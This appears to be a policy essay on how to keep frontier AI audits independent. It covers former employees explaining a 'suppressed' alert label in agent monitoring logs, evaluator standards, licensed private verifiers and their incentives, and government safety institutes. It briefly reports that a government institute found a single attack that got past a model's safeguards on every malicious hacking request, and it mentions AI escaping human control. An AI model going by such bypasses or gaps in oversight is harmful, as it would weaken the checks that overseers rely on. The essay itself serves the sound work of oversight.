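Suppose an AI company says that its staff reviewed every serious alert about its agents during a training run, and 300 of the 1,000 such alerts in the logs are labeled "suppressed". The claim is true if the label marks duplicates, but if it marks alerts that somebody switched off, nobody reviewed 30% of the serious alerts. The only person outside the company who knows what the label means is the engineer who designed it, who left eight months ago and still owns shares in the company.

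The lead auditor hires the engineer to answer one question, and the engineer says that the label marks duplicates. The lead auditor then signs a report that the monitoring was sound. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the engineer's answer, even though everyone has followed the rule and the engineer had no formal say in the conclusion.

The paper discusses a cruder version of this problem, in which a lead auditor acts as a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the work. It argues that this could happen under any rules, and suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing would give the lead auditor in the example a good reason to be careful, but it would not help them understand what the label means.

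The lead auditor could instead test the engineer's explanation. If the suppressed alerts are duplicates, each one should match another alert that staff did review. The lead auditor can pick 50 of the 300 at random and look for the matches, which takes far less expertise than designing the system did. If a tenth of the suppressed alerts had no match, a sample of 50 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. Readers would then no longer have to take the engineer's word for the explanation, even though it came from the engineer.

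Some explanations can't be tested this way. For example, the engineer might say that a strange passage in a model's reasoning was normal for that stage of training. The lead auditor could ask a second former employee, ideally from another team, without revealing the first answer. If there is no such person, the auditor should publish the conclusion with a warning that it depends on one person's reading, and describe that person's ties to the company. If the point is important enough, the auditor should say that the audit could not settle it.

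The example also involves a conflict of interest that rules on shares would not address. Even if the engineer had sold every share, admitting that the label hid ignored alerts would mean admitting to a bad design. The proposal should also let former employees explain systems they built or ran, but never judge those systems.

The subcontractor's task also shouldn't be so narrow that it prevents chance remarks like the one that gave the August investigators at OpenAI a useful clue. A contract could limit what the engineer decides and still invite the engineer to tell the lead auditor about anything else that looks wrong.

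Another option is to leave people with inside knowledge at the company but change whom they report to. Gomez and colleagues describe an internal audit function, which checks a company's controls and reports directly to its board. The company could staff it entirely with employees, outsource it, or appoint an internal head who brings in outside specialists. Employees pose less of a security risk than outsiders but raise more doubts about independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't consider such a team independent enough to reassure the public by itself, and Boeing's experience supports that view. An internal team could still help an outside auditor a lot, for instance by keeping records of alerts and decisions for the auditor to sample later.

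### Standards from governments, evaluators and companies

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

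To qualify under the code, evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models, adequate information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. A recent employee of an AI company would probably meet these conditions more easily than almost anyone else. The code also makes an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Because evaluators are already scarce, every rule that disqualifies people with ties to the industry makes it easier for a company to truthfully report that it found nobody suitable.

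Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which regulates the terms of their work more than their backgrounds. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI, Transluce, SecureBio and four other organisations founded in December 2025. AEF-1 forbids pay that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and protects their freedom to choose their methods.

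In applying the standard, SecureBio says it lets AI developers identify confidential business information in a draft, but doesn't let them redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. It also says it tells readers whether redactions affect its conclusions. Yet SecureBio is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that require Anthropic's approval to publish the review, so Anthropic could keep unfavourable findings from readers by withholding approval. SecureBio's principles cover assessments of models and may not apply to a review of a company's report, but it would help if SecureBio said which terms take priority.

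The companies' guidance leaves more to their discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate" and says these may help to confirm safety claims and supplement the companies' expertise. A company that follows this guidance can decide that an assessment is not appropriate.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more demanding, but its recommendations mostly concern the tests. It recommends that evaluators report which claim they tested, which version of the system they used, how much computing power they allowed, and how they checked for problems such as cheating. It doesn't recommend that they report who paid them or whether they used to work for the company. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), includes potential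 conflicts of interest in its short list of minimum disclosures.

OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. This is sensible, because a poor set-up can make a model look less capable than it is. When the UK's AI Security Institute increased a model's computing budget tenfold on a set of hacking exercises, performance improved by up to 59%. OpenAI's staff know better than outsiders how to get the most out of their models, and their advice here tends to produce more alarming results. An evaluator should still try other set-ups, since OpenAI may have overlooked a better one.

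Roughly as one would expect, the documents written by evaluators protect evaluators' freedom to choose their methods and publish, while those written by companies let companies decide when to invite an evaluator.

### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom wants governments to create a market for private auditors. As independent policy analyst Keller Scholl describes the proposal, a government would set safety standards based on outcomes and license independent verification organisations to check whether AI developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would need certification from a licensed verifier and would receive partial protection from some lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence.

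Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar idea in 2023. Their private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on developers, whereas a verifier under Fathom's proposal can do little except refuse certification, and it loses a customer if it does. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such verifiers would check, although his proposal gives them more power over companies than Fathom's does.

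One argument for licensing auditors is that experts are scarce, and private firms can pay them more than governments usually do. Competition also gives these firms a reason to find faster and better ways of measuring risk. Officials would decide how safe AI must be, and specialists would work out how to measure that safety. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Licences would also help clients who can't tell which auditors are competent.

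Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that the same incentives failed before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. If one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies also had government certification, but any penalty for bad ratings would come years later and would never threaten their survival, while a strict agency lost business immediately.

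Scholl adds that customers may not demand strict verification. People who buy a building want a strict fire code because a fire would burn their own property. But a business that buys an AI system may bear only a small part of the harm the system could cause, and may think a lightly checked product has more features.

The objection is stronger for rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official standard requires a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster to be at most 1 in 1,000, and a lenient verifier approves a model whose chance is 1 in 100. That model would have about a 90% chance of causing no disaster in ten years (0.99^10), compared with 99% for a model that just met the standard. A government that waited for bad outcomes would therefore learn very little about which verifiers were lenient.

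The verifier can do the same arithmetic. If leniency brings in an extra $5 million a year and the licence is worth $50 million, leniency is profitable as long as the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 10%. If the government revoked licences only after disasters, that chance would be about 1% in this example, and the expected loss would be $0.5 million a year.

This is a serious problem for standards that rely on outcomes alone, but a government could also revoke licences for bad work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditing in the United States. The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from audit firms whose work was poor. An auditor with a substantial chance of facing such a check each year would have a reason to be careful long before any disaster.

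Scholl also considers assigning verifiers at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That seems too pessimistic. The Gujarat trial combined random assignment with higher pay for more accurate auditors, and an AI regulator could similarly give more assignments to verifiers that did well in repeat audits. Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

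The legal protection is harder to defend. It gives developers a reason to take part, but the public gets little in return if the checks are shallow. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against giving companies "something for nothing" in this way.

Repeat audits also need qualified people. If the government has no experts of its own, it has to hire one verifier to check another, and both may share assumptions and former colleagues.

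### Public institutes with their own experts

A government can employ the experts itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about four times as many technical staff as METR lists, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources. Both are publicly funded, so neither has to win contracts from the companies it tests. UK AISI tests whether AI systems can help with weapons and cyberattacks, harm society, or act on their own. It publishes more than most government evaluators, but still a limited amount.

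Public institutes recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior posts, so it has to manage the same conflicts of interest as a private auditor. Governments also struggle to match the industry's pay, which is one reason *Frontier AI Auditing* favors a non-profit overseer with government backing that could pay more than a government salary.

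Staff also move from the institutes to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, later joined Anthropic. Tomek Korbak worked at the UK institute, and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, before they joined OpenAI. Korbak's concern for METR's access during the Hugging Face inquiry doesn't fit the usual worry about such moves. A former evaluator may understand better than other employees what an outsider needs to see. But a few well-known cases don't show what most leavers do, or whether the prospect of a company job affected their work beforehand. A useful first step would be a yearly count of leavers by destination, with a list of the companies each had recently tested.

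The institutes' greatest weakness is access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of January 2026, they needed developers' consent, just as private evaluators did. The UK institute's experts can still achieve a lot. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found a single method of attack that got past its safeguards on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI had chosen and supplied the requests, but the experts needed no insider to explain the result.

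The United States has tried relying on a private company for some of this work. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which the US AI Safety Institute would help create the tests and Scale AI, a data company, would run them. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the government. Scale AI argued that a testing operation inside government would be costly and slow to build. A few months later Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale AI. A private evaluator that a government depends on can lose its independence through a single purchase like this.

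Public institutes also answer to politicians, who may want their own country's companies to succeed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that several governments share the power to appoint and remove an overseer's board, so that no single government controls it. Governments already cooperate on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The network's guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), describes these evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI, so the public institutes evidently don't expect to do all the testing themselves.

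The EU has done the most to combine public powers with private expertise. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. METR already has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on assessing the risk that AI systems escape human control. If the Commission also appointed METR to evaluate a model, the law would secure METR's access to it even if the company disliked the findings.
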